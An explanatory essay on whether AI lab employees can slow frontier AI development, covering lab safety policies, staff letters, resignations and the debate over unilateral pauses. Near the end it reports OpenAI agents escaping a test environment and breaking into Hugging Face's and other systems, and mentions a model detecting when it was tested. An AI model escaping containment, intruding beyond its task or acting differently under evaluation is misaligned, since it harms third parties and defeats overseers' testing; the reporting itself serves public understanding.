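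Buterin told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that it is not necessarily a disaster if attack is easier than defence in one area, because strong defences elsewhere may still limit the harm. But his historical examples of successful defence, such as the recovery of the ozone layer, mostly involved damage that people had years to repair. They might have less time to respond to an AI that escaped human control.

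Published weights would also help rivals catch up and give developers outside a voluntary pause a model to build on. The hardware limit would reduce this problem, since developers need industrial chips to train a frontier model whether or not they publish it. People could still run existing open models on their own computers, as Buterin wants. But without the limit, his support for open models could make AI development harder to slow.

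## What can safety staff slow from inside a lab?

No government or lab has adopted Buterin's hardware limit, so a lab's own employees are still best placed to interrupt a training run. Safety staff see models long before the public does and run many of the tests that executives base their decisions on, but they seldom make those decisions themselves.

| What staff can use | Who makes the final decision |
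|---|---|
| Tests before release | At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he names; at Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| A written safety policy | Executives apply it; at Anthropic, the board approves changes |
| A share of compute | Executives |
| Advice | The executive who receives it |
| A collective letter | Whoever it addresses, usually executives or a government |
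| A vote on the board | A majority of the directors |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy. In 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, so a senior executive held even the safety officer's vote.

### How OpenAI acts on a test result

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no precedent. A test result leads to a decision in four steps:

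1. Staff run automated tests, using a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, and write up the results.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can first ask for slower studies by experts.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group recommends whether to go ahead.
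4. The chief executive or a delegate decides. The board may reverse the decision.

A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified strong enough safeguards. In AI research, one sign of a Critical model is that it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, or about four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months. This is the closest the framework comes to a speed limit, but the limit is high. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace in October 2026 was only 1.9 times the pace of a year earlier.

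The advisory group cannot block anything. Executives appoint its members for one-year terms and can decide without it. Rosenbacke and colleagues contrast this kind of arrangement with a rocket launch, where any station can stop the countdown by calling "no-go". OpenAI may relax a safeguard if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, as long as OpenAI says so publicly, stays more careful than the rival, and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

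The halt rule became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical result for Astra. The company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards and rewrote the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It released Astra the next month. The tests helped change a training decision, which the open letters of 2023 never did. But OpenAI also wrote the standard it had to meet before continuing. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had said it expected to update the rules before any model became Critical, but it was still rewriting them when Astra's results came in.

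Tests more often delay a release, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. Amodei says that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better protection against cyberattacks. In his reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he estimates that the company probably lost a large part of a lead of several months because of the delay. During the wait, selected partners used the models to strengthen their defences, and Anthropic could continue working on its next models.

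### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, matched levels of capability with protections called AI Safety Levels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause if it could not put the protections in place before its models reached the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make a biological weapon. It applied the third level of protection and released the model the same day.

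There is no public evidence that the promise ever stopped a training run. It may still have influenced the work, because staff who face a pause have a strong reason to finish the safeguards on time. Anthropic counts this pressure among the policy's successes.

Anthropic removed the unconditional promise in February 2026, after 29 months. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. In a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost quotes, Anthropic also mentioned "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

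The policy still commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if it has probably helped to double the rate of AI progress.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
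- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither commitment applies if one careless competitor is close behind, which is when a race is most dangerous. METR's estimate of the speedup, 1.9 times, is uncertain and just short of double. Even if progress doubled, Anthropic would have to delay only in one of these two situations. Under its policy, it would also "strongly consider" pausing in others.

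Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months that explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Staff experts write it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and the company's independent trust must also approve if the argument depends heavily on rivals being just as dangerous. At least 200 employees see the report without redactions, and staff can report violations anonymously. These rules make it harder for executives to hide a danger from staff, but they don't let staff stop a training run.

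According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe that it broke its word, and some have concluded that no lab's safety promises are worth anything. Anthropic's reasoning fits the race models, in which one lab's near-total halt delays the frontier by only two months. But the change also reduced its safety staff's leverage. Under the old policy, they could insist on a pause by showing that a safeguard was missing, whereas now they must also convince executives that the company is in a position to pause.

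### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google agreed to help the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. The next year about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

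The protest clearly changed Google's decision. But other contractors, including Palantir, took over the work, and the Pentagon expanded it. By 2026 Maven had become a system for choosing targets and planning attacks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* repeats an estimate that Maven lets 20 people do targeting work that once took 2,000. Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025.

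Google could also afford to give in, because the contract was reportedly worth $9 million at first and the company's yearly revenue was over $100 billion. A frontier lab would give up its main business if it stopped training better models, so its staff would need far more leverage to make it stop.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff used their leverage to bring back their chief executive, Sam Altman, after the board dismissed him. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and one of the leaders of its long-term safety work, was among the four directors who dismissed Altman on 17 November, accusing him of not being "consistently candid" with them.

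More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The staff also had money at stake, because the dismissal put at risk a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within days, Altman was back, and Sutskever and two other directors had lost their board seats.

It is unclear how far the dispute was about safety. A law firm's review concluded in 2024 that the directors had not acted out of concern about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In any case, OpenAI did not announce a pause in training, and the board lost most of its members after trying to assert its authority.

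### A fifth of the compute

Sutskever and Jan Leike started OpenAI's Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had already secured.

The promised compute was a fixed amount, so its share of OpenAI's total would shrink quickly as the total grew. If OpenAI's compute grew 3.75-fold a year, the same rate as the world's stock of AI compute, then 20% of its 2023 total would equal 5% of the total after one year, 1.4% after two and 0.1% after four. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team would have taken little compute from capability research by the fourth year.

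Fortune reported in 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never got the promised compute and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike resigned that May, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, they wanted people who disclose risks to be protected from retaliation, because broad confidentiality agreements kept employees from speaking outside their companies. Anthropic now promises in its policy not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety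 concerns in public.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of rival labs published a joint letter on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day, shows that 267 were anonymous. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

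The letter warns that AI research may soon become automated and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. It asks the United States government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing frontier AI development. It does not ask any company to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself.

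Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Leike, who now works at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* includes statements from OpenAI and Anthropic endorsing the letter. OpenAI expected that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to control its pace. Anthropic pointed to its research on AI that improves itself. The companies gave up little by endorsing the letter, because it asked for tools that would bind their rivals too. Experts told Nolan that the labs want a neutral, government-backed body to check that everyone is slowing down.

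Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thinks the letter understates the danger. He argues that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of disaster, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz replies that the mild wording let people sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down. He has a point, because the signatories included people who train the models. One of them, Geoff Penington of OpenAI, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but that "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

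The letter did not directly reduce any input to AI development. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some training partly in response to it, but both companies were also investigating cases in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. They might have paused even without the letter.

### From letters to organising

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, employees at several labs urged executives to pause until they had proper safeguards. Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, according to a New York Times report in The Irish Times. Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to go public, and feared that agreeing among themselves to pause would violate antitrust law.

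Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff that week, according to the report. The coalition wants stronger safeguards and aims to help employees collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin asked employees who were thinking of leaving to consider how they could use their leverage if they stayed. The coalition is not yet publicly known to have won a change to a training run.

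The potential power of collective action by staff depends on how many people join and what work they do. In 2023, over 90% of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. By one count quoted by Mowshowitz, which uses LinkedIn figures for workforce size, 3.3% of OpenAI's staff, 9.8% of Anthropic's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed the July letter by the end of its first day. The signers had not threatened to stop working.

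If the safety staff alone refused to work, a lab would lose its testers. It might have to delay a release, or it might test less. To slow the training itself, the coalition would need the people who design and run it to join.

### Does safety work speed a lab up?

Some critics think safety staff speed up AI development. A model that follows instructions reliably is a better product, and a company with a careful reputation may find it easier to win customers, recruits and official approval. The extra revenue can pay for more compute.

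The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two of a model's answers and choose the better one. Engineers train a second model to predict these choices, and train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including members of their safety teams, showed in 2017 that about 900 comparisons could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They wanted a way to give AI goals that are hard to write as a formula.

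In 2022 OpenAI used RLHF to make GPT-3 follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The small model was much better at doing what people asked, though it had no more knowledge than the large one. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same method later that year, and its success started an investment boom.

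Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, replied in 2023 that other methods would probably have made chatbots useful before long. OpenAI's own experiments partly support this. When its researchers trained GPT-3 only on good answers that people had written, without RLHF's comparisons, it still improved, but by less. RLHF therefore probably brought the boom forward, but companies would have been very unlikely to leave such a profitable product unbuilt for many years without it.

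Other safety work clearly drives away some of a lab's customers. Amodei says Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so many harmless requests that biologists joke about them, and that competitors advertise their looser rules. Tests for dangerous abilities do little to make a model more useful, and they can delay its release. But Mowshowitz expects that labs would sell more if they moved resources into alignment, even if this slowed their progress in raw capability a little. Both can be right, because they mean different kinds of safety work.

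Moving compute into safety need not slow a lab either. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a single regulated lab that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. The length of the takeoff and the assumed risk at full speed are the same as in Gan's model of the race. The table shows what happens if a regulator roughly triples the safety share, at the same total cost to customers:

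| Where the extra safety compute comes from | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Longest delay | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 5% | 45% | none | 75% |
| Customers | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | none | 58% |
| Capability research | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 1.2 months | 55% |

The result in the third row depends on the assumption that customers cannot use the compute freed when the takeoff ends. If they can, the lab should take the compute from customers now, because they would lose more from a delay. The answer also changes if the lab already puts more than about 64% of its compute into capability research. A small cut to that research then causes less delay, so the extra safety compute should come from there. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on paying customers. The other 73% or more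 includes free users and some safety work, so the share for capability research could be below 64%.

Gan also considers safety work that makes models more capable, as RLHF did. In the model, this makes a safety rule less of a burden because better models arrive sooner, so a regulator who knew about the effect could require more safety for the same burden. A regulator who didn't know could end up with a risk 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary if customers can use the freed compute. If safety work doesn't improve capability, not knowing how well it works raises the risk by at most 0.15 points.

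A lab's speed and the danger it creates can also move in opposite directions. In Gan's model of a race between three labs, extra safety work led the labs to speed up their capability research, but the risk of catastrophe fell. This is the strongest reply to the critics, though it assumes that the safety research works. It is less useful to someone who wants laws and institutions to have more time to catch up, because the labs would reach the most powerful AI sooner.

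A rule that reserves compute for safety would have to define safety research carefully. Otherwise a lab could meet its quota with work that mainly improves its products, and outsiders would struggle to detect this without help from the staff who do the research.

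## Should worried staff stay, or quit and speak out?

Researchers who think their lab is moving too fast can stay and argue with executives, or resign and argue in public. Several people at OpenAI resigned in 2024, and NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* lists the best known. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left because he no longer trusted the company's leaders, and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have limited what he could say. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy, resigned hours before Sutskever and Leike did, and called on the labs to slow down. William Saunders, who had worked on their Superalignment project, compared OpenAI to the Titanic. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, the head of safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that the "world is in peril".

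The 2024 departures changed how OpenAI treated people who left. After journalists published the terms of its exit agreements, the company stopped asking departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and released most former employees from that promise. But no lab has publicly linked a change in training to any of these resignations, and some who left went on to build AI elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic the month he left, and Sutskever founded a new company to develop superintelligence.

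### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the labs were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". He denied that this was a marketing stunt, and said that executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private.

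NDTV reports that Coxon left two months before his equity was due to vest, or become fully his. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that Coxon pledged in November to donate his equity, which suggests that he still held some from one of the two companies. Giving up money made it harder for critics to call his warning self-serving, but it isn't evidence that his forecast is right.

The warning spread much further than earlier ones. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes this mostly to timing. The Hugging Face attack and a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI had already made people outside the industry pay attention to AI. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted. Kokotajlo's interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan came out the same day, and politicians including Senator Bernie Sanders took up the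 subject. Lambert suspects that Coxon asked safety groups to amplify his post, but thinks nobody expected the reaction.

Lambert's account of the attention the story received is useful because he disagrees with Coxon about the danger. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, and expects AI to improve itself more slowly than many lab researchers expect. But his account is an impression, without poll or audience figures to support it. It supports the claim that the story spread unusually widely, but can't be used to estimate how many people changed their minds.

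### What followed, and what Coxon caused

Amodei published his call to slow frontier AI development on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. The employees' appeals to executives and the bills to ban superintelligence came the same month. Much of this had begun before Coxon left, so his resignation can't explain all of it.

The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* attributes the change of mood to resignations and the uncontrolled behaviour of AI agents, and describes Amodei's essay as a response to the Hugging Face attack. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, published in August, reports that Sanders had already demanded a pause too.

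| After 8 September | Already under way |
|---|---|
| Amodei called for slower development | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Amodei had signed that month's staff letter |
| Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence | Sanders had told OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause, and was promoting a bill against new data centres |
| Employees at several labs pressed executives to pause | More than 1,000 lab employees had signed the July letter |

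Coxon probably affected how soon these things happened and how many people noticed. He most plausibly influenced the pressure from employees, who were reacting to the departure of someone in their own position. His link to the bills is weaker, and Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

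Executives have reason to worry about even a single resignation. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that labs fear their staff will conclude that they work for the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep skilled people. Amodei, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, describes using this competition for staff to influence other companies. He says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that some recruits name a practice only because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

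So far, this pressure has influenced labs' safety practices more than their pace of development. A lab can publish a safety report like its rival's without falling behind, but if it stops training models, it may lose the researchers who want to work on the most capable ones.

### The case against SURA

Some people in AI safety want every worried employee to do what Coxon did. Scott Alexander argues against them in *Against SURA*, where SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". By his definition, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in a reply published on 2 November, a company that takes the danger seriously must stop regardless of what its rivals do. Its employees should quit, even if they work on safety and think their company is better than its competitors. A country that takes the danger seriously should unilaterally ban or heavily restrict AI development. Alexander complains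 that SURA has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

His argument has three main premises:

1. A mutual pause that includes governments, which he calls Plan A, would be best but probably won't happen.
2. Much of the chance of avoiding disaster therefore depends on a fallback, Plan C, which needs safety-minded people in the leading labs.
3. If those people leave, or their companies stop alone, they weaken Plan C without making Plan A likely enough to compensate.

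Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) summarises Plan C in four steps. The safety-minded companies race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause. They then put all their effort into making one AI safe, and release it just before less careful companies catch up.

Alexander was defending a mutual pause long before this dispute. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, from March 2026, a supporter keeps proposing a verified agreement with China while an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause that nobody has proposed. SURA's supporters do propose a unilateral pause, which helps explain why Alexander thinks SURA could harm Plan A too. Mowshowitz instead expects calls to stop and public resignations to make a mutual pause somewhat more likely, though he thinks his practical difference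 with Alexander is smaller than it looks.

### Is Plan C worth protecting?

Alexander puts the overall chance of AI catastrophe at 25%, and thinks a very well executed version of Plan C would work more than 90% of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told him it was "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

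Mowshowitz is less certain than either of them, but he lists several ways Plan C could fail. The methods might not work on much more capable systems. They might work in principle, but the labs might carry them out badly, judging by their present performance. Even if the labs built AI that did what people intended, people might use it in ways that ended in disaster. He still agrees with Alexander that it makes sense to seek Plan A while preparing for Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point.

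An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on Plan C. Suppose Plan A has a 10% chance of happening and would prevent disaster 95% of the time. If it doesn't happen, Plan C prevents disaster with probability c. Suppose also that a wave of resignations would raise the chance of Plan A to 15% but reduce c by a tenth.

If c is 75%, the resignations lower the overall chance of avoiding disaster from 77% to about 72%. If c is 20%, they raise it from 27.5% to about 29.6%. They make no difference when c is about 35%. Alexander and Habryka could therefore agree about how resignations affect politics and the labs, and still give a worried researcher opposite advice if their estimates of c differed.

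### Is it permissible to do the work at all?

Some critics of the labs reject this kind of calculation. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Shapira in the interview *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* that "you don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic".

Mowshowitz takes a milder position. He calls racing to superintelligence under present conditions "rather deontologically evil". In deontological ethics, some acts are wrong even if they lead to better results. Mowshowitz is not a deontologist, and he accepts that a person might sometimes do such an act after weighing the harms and benefits. But he thinks that person needs a very good reason and should not pretend the work is innocent. He rejects the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. He also rejects Alexander's comparison between building frontier AI and using it, because one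 customer's subscription contributes far less to the danger than a researcher's work.

Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, defends taking safety jobs at AI labs. He argues that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have plenty of talented applicants, so if a worried researcher refuses a job, someone equally able who does not care about extinction will take it. The lab would move just as fast, and the replacement might hide the faults of current models instead of studying methods that could work on superintelligence. He advises people who take these jobs to announce in advance what would make them resign.

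His argument is persuasive about any single job but less so about the whole field, because if all the worried researchers refused such jobs, the labs would run short of people who know the subject. It also doesn't settle the question for someone who agrees with Elmore, since a person can have a duty not to take part in something even when it will happen anyway.

### A pause that can end

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, objects that Alexander attacks an unusually weak form of unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a stronger one, in which a lab announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capability research too. The lab moves the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them, and resumes training if other labs don't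 pause in response.

Under this plan, the lab keeps its safety-minded people and risks only part of its lead, so Alexander's third premise applies much less. Suppose an unanswered pause costs the lab L months of its lead, while an answered one gives everybody M extra months for safety work. If a month of lead and a month of shared pause are equally valuable, the pause is worth trying when the chance that rivals follow is greater than

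L / (L + M)

If the lab waits two months for an answer, and a successful pause would last a year, the chance of success must be above 14% (2/14). If the lab stops indefinitely and loses a year's progress before giving up, the chance must be above 50%. Alexander could reply that a month of lead is worth more than a month of shared pause, because Plan C uses the lead at the most dangerous moment. If a month of lead is worth three times as much, the chance of success for the two-month pause must be above 33% (6/18).

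The effect of a pause also depends on what the lab stops. Lifland estimates that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. Such a pause would require little sacrifice from the lab, but it would also give rivals little evidence that the lab was serious. Irving's wider version, which also pauses small-scale research, would require a larger sacrifice and give rivals stronger evidence.

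A conditional pause, in which a lab stops only if named rivals also stop, looks safer for the lab than pausing alone. Alexander therefore considers it easier to arrange, but Irving disagrees. A lab that pauses alone can define the pause around its own teams and projects, while one that promises to pause if others do must judge whether a rival has really stopped and what the rival will do next. The evidence would often be ambiguous, and companies seldom base large decisions on ambiguous evidence.

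The fate of one such pledge supports Irving. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country also paused. He answered "I think so", according to the transcript in Shapira's *Special Report*. In March, campaigners called a protest to demand the same promise from other labs. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026) reports that Anthropic had expressed interest, but that its new safety policy stopped short of a commitment. Later, a policy lead at Google DeepMind posted a meme mocking a coordinated slowdown, and Shapira asked whether Hassabis had been speaking for the company. The Tribune reports that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August. His answer had never become a rule that his successor would have to follow.

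Governments could also use a reversible pause. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to persuade China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research, but as slowly as it could without losing.

### If every group trusts only itself

Buterin, who has admired Alexander since he was a teenager, bases his objection on Alexander's own essays from the 2010s. In one, Alexander distinguished weapons that work equally well for everybody, such as violence, from those that favour people who are right, such as logical debate. Buterin draws a version of the golden rule from these essays, which is that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

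Buterin argues that Plan C fails this test. A group that believes AI is dangerous, and trusts itself more than its rivals, concludes that it should build powerful AI first. But its rivals can reason the same way. An American company may distrust a Chinese one, which may distrust the American government, and each then has a reason to speed up. If they all follow Plan C, they create the race it was supposed to help them survive. Buterin compares Alexander's careful version of the plan with an American entrepreneur's nationalistic one, and finds that they recommend much the same behaviour. He has only medium confidence in his argument.

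*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's answer on X. Alexander says he wants a bargain too. His first choice is a mutual pause with governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If both fail, he does not think the better side should surrender. Similarly, he dislikes war but would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like a world without nuclear weapons but does not want any country to disarm while its enemies stay armed. He also supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and stays on X so that bad people do not dominate it.

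Ben Pace replies with analogies of his own. In one, drug cartels plan to overthrow the Mexican government, and a second militia arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the second militia or arrest it too. In another, two countries race to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction, one of them to disarm the other. In the last, which is about AI directly, a company that works on AI safety decides to build a doomsday device because its staff are better people than its competitor's, and an employee has to decide whether to stay.

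A Ukrainian soldier does not endanger humanity by defending Ukraine, but in Pace's examples the better side creates the same danger as the worse one. Which set of analogies fits AI depends on how much safer the careful lab's system would be. If that system had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's had a 50% chance, helping the careful lab win would matter a great deal. If the chances were 85% and 90%, it would hardly matter who won, and stopping both would be far more valuable.

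In Pace's examples about governments, the reader also has a power that an employee lacks. A government may be able to stop both militias, but someone who leaves Anthropic cannot stop OpenAI. These examples are therefore a better argument for regulating every lab than for leaving one.

### One researcher's choice

Consider a safety researcher who is deciding whether to resign. If she leaves, the lab hires someone else and moves just as fast. Let one unit be a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, and use these variables:

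- S is the benefit of her safety work, here 10 units.
- q is the share of that benefit her replacement would provide, here 70%.
- I is the value of her influence on colleagues and executives, which the replacement would not have, here 2 units.
- p is the chance that her resignation becomes a major public event, here 5%.
- V is the benefit if it does, here 60 units.

Staying is worth S(1 − q) + I, or 5 units. Resigning is worth p × V, or 3 units. She should stay, but fairly small changes can reverse the answer:

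| What changes | Value of staying | Value of resigning | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 3 | Stay |
| The replacement is just as good (q = 100%) | 2 | 3 | Resign |
| Executives ignore her (I = 0) | 3 | 3 | Equal |
| The public is more receptive (p = 10%) | 5 | 6 | Resign |
| The public is tired of warnings (p = 1%) | 5 | 0.6 | Stay |
| Her work mainly speeds the lab up (S = −10) | −1 | 3 | Resign |

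With the other numbers fixed, resigning is better once p exceeds 8.3% or q exceeds 90%. Halberstadt's argument therefore works only if the replacement is equally able but less useful for safety. If the replacement did everything she does, her influence would be her only reason to stay.

The least certain number is p. Of the seven people on NDTV's list who resigned, only Coxon set off a reaction on this scale, which would make p about 14%. But the list includes only people who made the news, so the figure for an ordinary researcher must be lower. The value of p also changes with events. Coxon resigned when the public was ready to listen, and a researcher who gave the same warning a year earlier might have got only a few sympathetic replies.

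Influence inside a lab is hard to estimate too. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. A researcher who expects executives to treat her findings the same way should set *I* close to zero.

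### Staying in order to bargain

Researchers can increase their influence by acting together. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a follow-up to the dispute, proposes that they organise, with or without a formal union. American labour law protects "concerted activity" by as few as two workers, and an employer may not fire them for striking over working conditions. Some safety demands count as working conditions, such as protection for whistleblowers. Strikes over other safety issues are not protected, but Alexander thinks a company would not fire dozens of its best researchers because they are too hard to replace.

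Alexander suggests that staff at two labs could agree to a conditional pause of their own. For example, OpenAI might want to build a looped transformer, a design whose reasoning is harder to monitor, because it fears Anthropic will build one first. OpenAI's researchers could refuse if Anthropic's researchers promised to strike if their company tried it. This partly answers Irving's worry about ambiguous evidence, because the people checking the promise would work inside both companies and know what they were being asked to build. Antitrust law restricts agreements between workers less than agreements between companies, though Alexander admits that this example may be close to the legal limit. Meta or Google DeepMind could also still build the design.

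Organising is risky. According to Alexander, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October after accusing them of leaking information about its experiments with looped transformers, accusations that now seem false. For people who would rather blow the whistle or resign, he recommends legal advice from the nonprofit Psst, and he says those who leave should draw public attention to their departure, as Coxon did. He adds that employees can threaten to resign unless the company makes a particular change, which may achieve more than leaving without a demand.

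Alexander wants employees to act soon because AI that can do their research might start to make them obsolete in 2027. In the example above, obsolescence would push q towards 100% and favour resigning. It would also weaken a strike, since a lab whose models could do the strikers' work might keep training without them.

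## What caused the pauses of 2026, and did they slow anything?

Since 2023, campaigners had been asking the labs to stop training. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, and both published accounts of what they had halted and why. These pauses are the best available test of who can influence the pace of frontier AI, though much of the evidence comes from the two companies.

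### The breach at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that somebody had broken into its systems a few days earlier. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that the intruders were probably its own AI agents. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of several models with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The agents got out of the test environment and entered other organisations' computers, which was not part of their task. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a research model it had never released. METR investigated independently and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

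The agents had also compromised the infrastructure OpenAI uses for research, so the problem affected training as well as testing. On 20 July, the company temporarily shut down a service that its training runs depended on, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

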